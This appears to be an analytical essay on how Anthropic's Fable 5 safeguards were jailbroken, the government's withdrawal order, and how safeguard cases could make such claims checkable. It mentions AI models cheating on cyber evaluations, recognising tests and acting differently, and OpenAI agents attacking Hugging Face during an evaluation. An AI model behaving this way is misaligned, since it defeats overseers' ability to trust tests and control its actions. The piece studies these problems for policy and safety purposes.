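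A wider margin therefore makes many jailbreaks minor that would otherwise have been harmful. It can't stop a disguise good enough to lower the score by 50 points, so its value depends on how far real jailbreaks lower the score. Anthropic's diagrams of the margin are illustrations, not measurements, so the claim that the vast majority of jailbreaks will stay inside it is a judgment.

When the classifier catches an attacker, the fallback to Opus 4.8 means the attacker gets help only from a model that was already on the market. On one exploit-writing benchmark, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a budget of 300, so Fable 5 could do some work before it was flagged. Anthropic concluded from results like these that Fable 5 provides no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8. For people who try to evade the classifiers, that conclusion depends on the quality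 of the red-teaming.

### What the blocks cost users

Anthropic chose broad blocks partly to launch sooner. In the June system card, it says it put robustness and coverage first for that reason and planned to improve precision afterward. In the month before launch, it also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem. For biology, Anthropic later estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

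The earlier release date led to needless blocks for users. The day after launch, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collected complaints from customers whose harmless questions had triggered the classifiers. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, had told Fortune (2026) that the company knew some benign requests would be blocked at first.

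A block also disrupts some users more than others. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice. One safeguard, aimed at work on competing AI models, did not use this fallback until Anthropic changed it on June 11. A software company that reaches Fable 5 through the API gets no substitute answer by default, only a refusal with a reason code. Its developers have to switch on the fallback or write their own. Without one, a block can halt a long automated job, whereas an app user would notice only a weaker answer.

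Anthropic set the classifiers to block penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to break into its systems, as well as red-teaming and bug-bounty work. Security professionals therefore lost the part of the model most useful to them. Anthropic says it will keep blocking this work until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. In the meantime, it recommends that security professionals use Opus 4.8 through a verification program. A measure of safety that counts only blocked attacks leaves out the harm to defense.

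On June 12 Anthropic cited the complaints in its own favor, writing that its safeguards were so strong that many users found them overly broad. Needless blocks are evidence that safeguards cover a wide range of requests, but not that they are hard to evade, because a system that blocks a greeting can still miss a well-disguised attack.

### Monitoring what gets through

Anthropic's monitoring depends on storing traffic for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company already kept individual subscribers' conversations, so the new 30-day rule affected only organizations that had arranged for zero data retention, under which Anthropic stored nothing they sent. To limit the intrusion, Anthropic bars its staff from reading the stored conversations by default, allows a small group of approved reviewers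 to open them in cases such as an automated flag, and logs every access.

According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the data retention rule still led Microsoft to restrict its internal use of the models, and banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because of privacy obligations. Mowshowitz considered Fable 5 obviously the best model available but listed data retention among the few reasons not to use it.

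Anthropic's *Covered Models* support page still gives 30-day retention as the default, so the headline about dropping the requirement goes too far. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption for their own internal business applications. A longer-term replacement will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud systems they control. The Stack reported in August that Anthropic was working on this with more than 100 customers. Until then, someone using a stolen account at an exempt company would still face the live classifiers but would leave no stored traffic to review. The exemption may be a sensible compromise, but it removes a safeguard for some customers that Anthropic's argument relies on.

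There is much less evidence for the monitoring claim than for the classifiers. The robustness tests measured whether attacks got through, not how quickly Anthropic would notice one that did. An outsider could test this by having a red team run a successful jailbreak without warning and timing the response, but Anthropic has described no such exercise for Fable 5. Amazon's discovery of a bypass could have served as an accidental test, but Anthropic's account credits Amazon's researchers with finding it and does not mention Anthropic's own monitoring. This may not be a failure, since Anthropic considers what the researchers did routine defensive work, which monitoring should perhaps ignore. Still, the public has no documented case of the system catching a jailbreak of Fable 5.

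Monitoring also helps only when the harm takes time. It can cut off a criminal group in the second week of a campaign, but the group keeps any exploit code the model delivered on the first day. For now, the claim that monitoring "quickly" stops successful attacks rests on Anthropic's judgment, and only Anthropic has the data to check it.

### Comparable to what is already available

Anthropic wrote on June 12 that its layers of defense made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already deployed across the industry. A little algebra shows what this depends on. Let *B* be the harm to expect from an attacker who uses a model already on the market, *U* the harm to expect if the same attacker had the new model without safeguards, and *p* the chance that the attacker gets past the safeguards and isn't stopped. If everyone who fails goes back to the old model, the release adds

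*p* × (*U* − *B*).

If *U* is ten times *B* and *p* is 1%, the release adds 9% to the existing risk, and most people would call the new total comparable to the old one. If *p* is 20%, it adds 180%, nearly tripling the total.

Nobody has measured *U* and *B* directly, but Anthropic's capability tests give some idea of the gap. In a test on an old version of Firefox, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. In another test, on reproducing known vulnerabilities, the models scored 83.8% and 78.1%. Success rates don't measure harm, but they suggest that an attacker would gain a great deal from Mythos 5 at some tasks and almost nothing at others. AISI tested an early version of Mythos 5 and judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside.

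The comparison with existing models therefore gives no independent reassurance. The model is plainly more dangerous than Opus 4.8 without safeguards, as Anthropic itself insists. With safeguards, the comparison holds only if *p* is small, and the evidence for that comes from the red-teaming and the monitoring.

After the shutdown, Anthropic made a more direct comparison by testing other models on the vulnerabilities from Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same ones. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If those results are right, this particular bypass gave an attacker nothing new. The results come from Anthropic, though another laboratory with the same report could repeat the tests. They also concern only one finding, and what one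 group of researchers extracted during launch week doesn't limit what a determined attacker could extract later.

### From "no worse" to "adequate"

If all four claims are true and Fable 5 added very little risk, an official with power over only that model has a strong argument for leaving it available. Withdrawing Fable 5 would not reduce the risk from Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so it would remove only the small extra risk, while users would lose everything the model offered them.

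A new model that adds little danger can still have inadequate safeguards, because the models already available may be too dangerous themselves. Anthropic's own figures give some reason to worry about this. Its automated attacker got through 57% of the offensive tasks on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests at all. Many of the tasks were simple, so these figures don't prove that the older models are unacceptably dangerous, but they do show that Fable 5 was being compared with models whose safeguards were weak. Some of those models were Anthropic's own, so the company had set part of the standard it asked officials to apply.

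Anthropic had an absolute standard available in its compliance framework, which sorts models into two tiers of cyber risk. A model in the lower tier gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but needs people to complete a large operation, while one in the higher tier can run such operations by itself and invent new methods. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower tier even without safeguards, and described the extra blocks on Fable 5 as its own choice. Yet it warned in the launch post that the same abilities, without safeguards, could cause serious damage. A lower-tier rating evidently doesn't mean that the risk is acceptable, so the framework can't supply the missing assumption.

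Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and calls the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible. It also concedes that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model, which would bypass all its classifiers and monitoring. Part of Anthropic's reply is that it does not judge the risk of such access to be higher than for other models on the market. Even if that is right, the comparison leaves out capability, since the same chance of theft poses a greater risk when the stolen model is more capable.

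Anthropic's last argument was about consistency. The company said that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially halt across the industry. This is a good objection to singling out Fable 5 but a weaker defense of the safeguards, because an official could accept it and conclude that the other models need restrictions too. Andy Jassy's warning to Bessent about all frontier models had also supported that conclusion.

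## The government's case for withdrawing the model

The administration never published a reasoned case for its order. The following week, the University of Sydney academic Francesco Bailo noted in CNA's *Why the US government shut down Anthropic's latest Claude AI model* that the government still had not publicly given a reason. Readers have to piece together the officials' argument from one long social media post, a few remarks by named officials and more by unnamed ones.

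The strongest version of the government's case is roughly that the model underneath Fable 5 was better at hacking than anything else on the market, and that Anthropic had called the model's predecessor too dangerous for general release. Only the safeguards stopped anyone with an account from using those abilities. Then a credible partner showed a way past the safeguards, and Anthropic would neither fix the flaw at once nor take the model down in the meantime. Officials could not yet tell how far the bypass reached, but the harm might come fast and be impossible to undo, so they forced the model offline.

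### Sacks's account

David Sacks, a former White House AI "czar" who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote on June 13 that a trusted partner of both sides had got past the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. Amodei had called the jailbreak minor, but Sacks replied that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, saying it had lobbied for regulators to treat Mythos as a cyberweapon and then put its consumer product ahead of safety.

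Sacks said his account was what he believed to be true after talking with people inside and outside government, so it is second-hand, although the press often treated it as the administration's own. He was also a longstanding critic of Anthropic, and Herrera and Nolan write that in October he accused it of seeking regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Their reporting supports his claim that officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the models, but his claim that the Pentagon dispute played no part is much harder for outsiders to check.

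His reply assumes that the bypass gave users the cyberweapon, which is the point in dispute. Amodei argued that it gave them only the kind of help they could get elsewhere.

### The bar that Mythos set

An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The official said any future model at that level would have to go through the administration, so that the government could make sure its own security apparatus was "hardened enough". This answers the complaint that officials singled out one company, since a consistent rule would affect only that company if no other developer's models were above the bar. But the official did not say what the bar measures.

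Anthropic had supplied much of the evidence for this premise. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for almost thirty years. An official could believe the company's claim. Anthropic can fairly answer that it was describing a model without Fable 5's safeguards.

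TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*, which draws on The Economist, reports a more dramatic claim. On June 11, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner quoted General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, as saying that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorized exercise. No government agency has confirmed this. If the claim is true, officials had just learned that their own networks were not "hardened enough", which would help explain their hurry. But an exercise in which authorized testers used Mythos is not evidence that a member of the public could get the same help from Fable 5.

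### Who had checked the finding

Amazon was a credible source because it had the expertise and, as a major investor in Anthropic, stood to lose money if the warning hurt the company. Its interests were mixed, though, because it also competes with Anthropic in AI. According to Bracy, who cites Politico, officials felt that Amazon had given them "proof". It was good evidence that someone could get past the safeguards, but Anthropic had conceded at launch that jailbreaks would probably remain possible. The evidence of a bypass did not establish whether it opened up anything dangerous.

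The NSA also reportedly reviewed the finding. A review by government specialists before the order would strengthen the case considerably, but there is little public evidence of one. According to the Washington Post, the agency already wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so that request can't have been based on Amazon's discovery. The NSA's rejection of Anthropic's first fixes came afterward. The official who told Axios that the government had run its own tests did not say which agency ran them or when.

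The NSA had probably used Mythos 5. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) links to a June story that, according to its headline, reported that parts of the agency had lost access to the model in the supply-chain dispute.

To learn whether the technique in Amazon's report could get Fable 5 to do much harder things, specialists would have had to try it on harder tasks. Reading the report and finding it plausible, or repeating the technique and confirming that it worked, would not have told them. The officials quoted in these accounts do not describe anyone trying it on harder tasks before the letter went out.

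### Acting before the evidence is complete

Officials did not need to be sure. Let *q* be the probability that a bypass is serious, *L* the loss to expect from leaving the model up for another week if it is, and *C* the cost of withdrawing the model for that week. Withdrawal is the better choice when

*q* × *L* > *C*.

If *L* is 50 times *C* (an invented ratio), withdrawal makes sense whenever *q* is above 2%. An official who put the chance at 5% would be right to withdraw the model, even though the bypass would be harmless 19 times out of 20. So Anthropic could not win the argument just by showing that the evidence was thin.

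*L* might be large for cyberattacks. An attacker may get working exploit code from the model in an afternoon, and withdrawing the model a week later will not recover the code or any records stolen with it. A withdrawn model, however, can be released again. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes a senior White House official as saying "our hands were tied". That overstates it, since officials could have waited, but someone who believed *L* was enormous might well have felt that way.

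The weakness of this argument is that it could justify withdrawing almost any frontier model. All of them have jailbreaks, and with a ratio of 50 to 1, any report with more than a 2% chance of being serious would be enough for withdrawal. Officials never said what ratio they had in mind or how likely they thought a serious bypass was. Without some minimum standard of evidence, this rule would keep models permanently at risk of removal.

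*L* should also include only the harm that withdrawal would prevent. If attackers can readily get the same help from another model, *L* is close to zero, and even certainty that the safeguards can be bypassed is a poor reason to withdraw the model.

Precaution is also a better reason for a short pause than for a long one, because the point of the pause is to find out whether the fear was justified. The order had no end date, but the government did use the 18 days before it lifted the controls to test the safeguards and demand changes. A pause can still do harm that outlasts it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. If he is right, officials may hear about the next jailbreak later than they heard about this one.

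### Whether other models set the standard

Anthropic's main defense was that other models could already do everything the bypass revealed. A government has good reasons not to accept that as its standard. Existing models may already be too risky, and if every developer could defend a release by pointing to rival models, officials could never restrict any model.

What Amazon's researchers extracted may also be a poor guide to what others could extract, since the researchers had Fable 5 for only a few days. Even if they extracted nothing important, getting past the safeguards still revealed a weakness. The same technique might be useless against a weaker model, which can't produce anything more harmful, but dangerous against a stronger one.

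However, the officials' case rests on a comparison with other models, which they told Axios were not national security threats because they fell below the Mythos bar. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, then by the officials' own standard, what came out of Fable 5 was not a national security threat. They can still argue that the technique itself is the danger, but then they need some evidence that it could reach further than Amazon took it. That evidence seems to be missing from everything the government has said in public.

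### The charge of overconfidence

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and was "overly confident". Another senior official said the company's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

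The charge of overconfidence makes more sense if it concerns how quickly Anthropic decided that this bypass was minor, since the company had predicted that someone would break its safeguards. Officials had reasons to discount its word. Anthropic was judging its own product ahead of a stock market listing. In April, as Tom's Hardware notes, unauthorized outsiders had reached the restricted Mythos model using information from a data breach. The quarrel over who was on the partner list had followed.

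Outside experts have mostly sided with Anthropic on the finding itself. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic had given her the report to review, so she was not wholly independent. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, also reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic, according to TechSpot.

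The complaint that Anthropic would not fix the flaw at once is weak. Sacks expected the problem to be "easily resolved", but Anthropic's engineers and several agencies took more than two weeks to settle on a fix, so the demand that Friday to "fix it or take it down" was in effect a demand to withdraw the model. The stronger complaint is that Anthropic did not offer a short voluntary pause, which would have given both sides time to test the technique and might have kept Mythos 5 online for its vetted users. But a company that withdraws a product whenever an official mentions a jailbreak gives up any chance to argue that the jailbreak is harmless.

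### The suspicion about China

Some coverage suggests that officials had a more urgent reason to act. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor, cites one person familiar with the matter, who said that the White House acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. According to the article, it is unclear which organization was involved, how it got in and how the White House found out. Nolan's article in Fortune cites Semafor for the claim that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used Amazon's jailbreak, but the Semafor article does not say that the group used it.

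Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* connects this suspicion to the South Korean telecommunications company on Anthropic's partner list. Other news accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. If Gizmodo's guess is right, the access came through Anthropic's own program, no jailbreak was involved, and Anthropic had already cut the company off.

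The suspicion that a Chinese group had access to Mythos 5 remains unconfirmed, but it matters to the government's case because the jailbreak can't explain the whole order. Amazon's researchers got around strict cyber safeguards in Fable 5 that Mythos 5 did not have, so the flaw they found was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5. Officials needed a separate reason to distrust the people using that model, and access by a Chinese group would have been one.

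### What the government would have had to show

Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence and that the government had not followed a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Officials had a fair reason not to publish the technique, since that would have helped attackers. They could still have said what kinds of tasks it unlocked, how reliably it worked and which other models they had compared with this one. If that was too sensitive to publish, they could have shared these details with Anthropic's engineers in private.

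Two days before the order, the company had asked for stricter federal oversight, including the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, according to a Reuters story carried in Mediafax's *Anthropic dezactivează cele mai noi modele de IA*. A company can consistently want a statute to grant this power and object when officials improvise it, though Sacks could call that hypocrisy. The officials' best answer is that no such statute existed on June 12 and they thought they had an emergency.

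The order did not fit the emergency well. A broken safeguard is just as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, yet the order's wording would have let Americans keep using Fable 5. It worked against the jailbreak only because Anthropic had to cut off all users. The order also covered people from close allies. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters, in *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*, that it was "not well thought-out", since it barred even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research.

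Vetted defenders also lost access to Mythos 5. The cybersecurity experts who wrote to the administration said it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They could not have known there was no real risk, because they had not seen whatever evidence the government held. But Lutnick exempted selected American organizations on June 26, which shows that a narrower order was possible, and officials have not explained why they did not start with one.

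To justify withdrawing Fable 5, the government had to show a realistic chance that Amazon's technique, or a modest extension of it, would give attackers help that they could not get from GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic was unlikely to stop them in time. It did not have to prove that a catastrophe was coming. For Mythos 5, it had to show a problem with the people who had access.

Testers could have gathered some of the evidence on Fable 5 in a day by applying the technique to a dozen attack tasks that the older models fail. If Fable 5 had completed even two or three, the case for an immediate pause would have been strong, whether or not anyone published the details. If it had completed none, the officials' case would have rested mostly on their distrust of Anthropic. The government may have run such a test before sending the letter, but it has not released a result.

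## The critics' case that outsiders must be able to check

When Fable 5 came back, neither the company nor the government had published enough for outsiders to test its claims. Some critics think officials should give little weight to a company's assurance or a government's alarm when outsiders can't check it, even though either could be true.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by the developer or by firms it picked, whereas car buyers can look up independent crash tests and drug companies can't certify their own drugs. "Entirely" goes too far, since AISI and CAISI also test some models, but those tests are voluntary and the results often stay private.

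In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) makes a similar complaint about the government. The order of June 2 tells agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and lets the head of the NSA decide which models exceed the threshold. Researchers and journalists will have no way to learn what the threshold is or whether the agency applies it consistently. Lutnick's letter of June 12 left outsiders with the same problem, although the benchmark did not exist yet.

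### How a safeguard case is built

Engineers make such claims checkable with a safety case, a format that Britain formally introduced in nuclear regulation in 1965 and that other dangerous industries later adopted. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* quotes the UK defence ministry's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safeguard case applies the same format to misuse.

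Checking safeguards starts with a claim specific enough to test. No test could refute "our safeguards are strong", because the claim doesn't specify an attacker, a harm or an amount of risk. The AI Security Institute therefore asks developers to first turn their policies into requirements. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. Ideally, the developer also states which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming. It then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence about them, plans how to reassess them, and decides whether all this is enough.

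The developer next breaks the main claim into sub-claims that people can test separately, and that should together establish the main claim if they are all true. Each sub-claim needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence supports it. For example, if the evidence is that a red team failed to break the safeguards in 100 hours, the developer has to explain why that result is relevant to criminals. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find this step missing from an earlier template for cyber safety cases, which put evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

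*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lists a third kind of argument besides inability and control, that the model would behave well even if nothing stopped it from behaving badly. The case for relying on a classifier has to be a control argument, so evidence that the model behaves well or isn't very capable doesn't help much.

The last part is a list of findings that would defeat the case. The developer should write it before release, because afterward everyone has a reason to interpret a finding their own way. Clymer and colleagues include one such finding, which is that the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. The developer must then repair the safeguards or restrict access. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on such a list before June 9, they could have compared Amazon's report with it. They would probably still have argued, but about a much smaller question.

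### A worked case for a cyber classifier

Clymer and colleagues did not specify the type of harm, so the case below adapts their method to cyberattacks, using invented figures. A developer claims that, with safeguards on, its assistant adds no more than $5 million a year to the damage that unskilled attackers do to small companies' networks. The claim doesn't cover professional criminals or foreign governments.

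Suppose 200 unskilled people a year try to break into such networks, and each success costs the victim $1 million. With no assistant, two of them succeed. With an unprotected assistant, an attacker needs 40 answers and can use ten a day, so four days of work gives a 50% chance of success. If 60% of the attackers are willing to work that long, the number of successes is

200 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 60,

which is 58 more than with no assistant.

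The safeguards make the attack take longer. Let *r* be the number of requests an attacker needs, *Q* the number they can use per day, and *E*(*r*) the time it takes to get all of them past the safeguards. The chance of success that an attacker would have had after *r*/*Q* days now comes only after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. If the red team needs 12 days to get the 40 requests through, the attack takes 16 days instead of four. Suppose only 5% of attackers would keep going that long. Then

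200 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5

succeed, or three more than with no assistant. The added damage is $3 million a year, and the claim holds.

The same arithmetic can be used to work out how fast the developer has to react. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that cuts the evasion time from 12 days to one. The attack then takes five days, and half the attackers persist. Successes rise to 50 a year, which is 48 above the level with no assistant, or four extra per month. If the developer takes a month to repair the classifier, the added damage for the year is about $6.75 million and the claim fails. With a one-week repair, the total is about $3.9 million and the claim holds. Clymer and colleagues allow a month because, in their simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after the safeguards failed. They warn that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let people do serious damage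 within days.

These results depend on several sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks cover what unskilled attackers would ask for | Intrusion specialists wrote the tasks from real cases | Attackers get in by a common method that no task covers |
| The red team is at least as capable as the attackers | Hiring records, high pay for success, access to the same tools | An amateur does in one day what took the red team 12 |
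| The tested safeguards match the released ones | Version records | A technique fails in the test but works on the released system |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Comparisons of test sessions with real traffic | The model recognizes tests and acts differently |
| The developer can repair a broken safeguard within a week | Timed drills that staff don't know about in advance | A reported jailbreak still works after a week |

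Clymer and colleagues say the developer should pay red team members well for breaking in, and that the members should own no shares in the company. The developer should also not train the classifier on the team's attacks, except through the routine patching that real attackers would face too, because the classifier may otherwise just learn that team's habits.

Account bans need a separate test. If the developer kept banning its own red-teamers, it would learn little about the classifier. So in the main test, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. Another team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

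The sub-claim about test tasks is hard to support for cyberattacks because there are many ways into a network. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is unusually easy or close to harmless work. If the red team can't get help even with that, it probably can't get help with harder tasks. This seems reasonable unless the developer has tuned the classifier to watch for that one task.

Evaluators also can't safely assume that a model will follow the rules of a test. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

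The example also leaves out skilled attackers who need only one answer. AISI's testers got such an answer from Fable 5 within hours. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. The developer would need a separate case for these attackers and might not be able to make one.

Still, a case in this form gives outsiders something specific to dispute. Someone who thinks 15% of attackers would persist for 16 days, instead of 5%, would calculate 15 successes and $13 million in added damage, well over the limit. The two sides can then look for evidence about how patient attackers are, which is more useful than arguing about whether the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong".

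### Complete on paper and wrong

On September 2, 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a defence ministry team had written a safety case for the Nimrod, with another defence company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

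Haddon-Cave (2009), the lawyer whom the government asked to investigate, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review*. The safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. He concluded that a careful one would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). But the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Lord Cullen, who led a British rail accident inquiry, had earlier warned that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

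Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, has argued that the format encourages this failure because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. If a manager asks engineers to show that a system is safe, they will collect evidence that it is and stop when they have enough. Leveson would rather they try to show that it is unsafe. A longer document wouldn't help, because the same engineers would still be looking for evidence that the system is safe.

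For an AI developer, a clean red-teaming record can have the same effect as 30 years of safe flying. A team that expects its safeguards to hold will tend to treat each failed attack as confirmation and each successful one as minor. Anthropic's judgment that Amazon's finding was minor fits that pattern, though it may still have been right.

Independent review doesn't automatically solve this. Haddon-Cave gave QinetiQ a share of the responsibility, even though it was the independent check. An outside reviewer has to look for problems and be willing to report them.

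Feakins and colleagues call a safety case that only rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety". They worry that AI developers could end up producing such cases by arguing for safety at release, mostly from tests. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not because the aircraft didn't crash when tested. For a classifier, the developer would need to record why it chose the threshold, which known dangers it left open, and how it responded to earlier failures. The criticism is fair, but it's harder to act on for AI than for aircraft. An engineer can often explain why a fuel pipe won't leak, but nobody can yet explain in comparable detail why a large model refuses one request and answers another, so developers have to rely more on testing.

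One way to counter confirmation bias is to review the safety case alongside a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, and that they were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that an opposing argument would be useless for AI. The ministry also had a chance to learn from the Nimrod failure without giving up safety cases. It accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to writing safety cases, according to a December 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review*.

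### The limit that Fable 5's users could not see

Outsiders can check a safeguard only if they know when it is operating. At launch, Fable 5 users saw a notice when other safeguards blocked a request, but not when the safeguard against helping to develop frontier AI models took effect. In those cases, according to the newsletter article *Grounded*, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weaker answer.

Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph on page 13 of a 319-page system card. Users who read it could learn that the limit existed, but not whether it had affected a particular answer. Developers discovered the practice within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI called it "appalling".

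Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how people evaluate AI, objected that evaluators could not tell whether the model had failed a task or been blocked from completing it. Suppose an evaluator gives the model 100 AI research tasks, it completes 40, and the evaluator reports a 40% success rate (invented figures). If the hidden limit caused 30 of the failures, the model completed 40 of the 70 tasks it attempted at full strength, or 57%. The evaluator would have underestimated the model's ability without any sign that something was wrong.

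A hidden block also makes tests of the safeguards harder to interpret. When an attack fails, the red team needs to know whether the safeguard stopped it or the model couldn't do the task. A safeguard that worked gives some reason to expect a similar one to work again, but an attack that failed because the model lacked the skill may succeed on the next, more capable version.

Anthropic apologized within two days, called the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make every fallback visible, but it kept the restriction itself. Making fallbacks visible answers most of Kapoor's objection, because an evaluator can now count the blocked tasks separately. The hidden limit applied to AI development, so it doesn't directly cast doubt on the cyber tests. But it gave evaluators a reason to ask whether a developer has other safeguards they can't see, and they have to take the developer's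 word on that.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In the fall, OpenAI moved somewhat closer to the critics' position. In July, its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI then kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On September 28 the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

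The proposal concerns what a model might do during training, which is a different risk from customers misusing a released model, but some of its rules would suit a safeguard case too. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes them. A colleague must look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan for pausing training if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case. After a serious incident, it must publish what its investigation found.

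The dissent report resembles the risk case that Feakins and colleagues criticized, and it addresses Leveson's worry directly because it makes someone responsible for finding what is wrong. How well it works will depend on whether employees can write a damaging report without hurting their careers. The people with vetoes are also OpenAI executives. Bu reports that auditors must get enough access to verify the case. That access could matter more to outsiders than the vetoes, provided the auditors can publish what they find.

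Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but thought that following all of them still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wants OpenAI to count a model's failed attempts at forbidden actions as incidents. He also worries that the guidelines work by listing risks. A list can include every risk its writers know about and still omit the danger that matters, as happened with the Nimrod.

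By November 18 the proposal had at least partly become company practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it is released to the public. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This is a stronger internal check than an ordinary launch meeting, but the public still has to rely on OpenAI's account of its own reviews.

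One of OpenAI's earlier commitments is easier to test. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a model's activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. An auditor could check the response against those limits, whereas Anthropic's claim to stop misuse "quickly" includes no time limit.

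### Who would do the checking

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. A September memo from the Federation of American Scientists, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse to address this. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, pay them from industry fees, and assign them to companies. Garcia and Singh prefer supervised private auditors to a federal agency because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence.

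The fees would be opt-in, which makes the plan easier to adopt but weaker. The developer most worried about an audit could stay out, unless a law or its customers pushed it to join.

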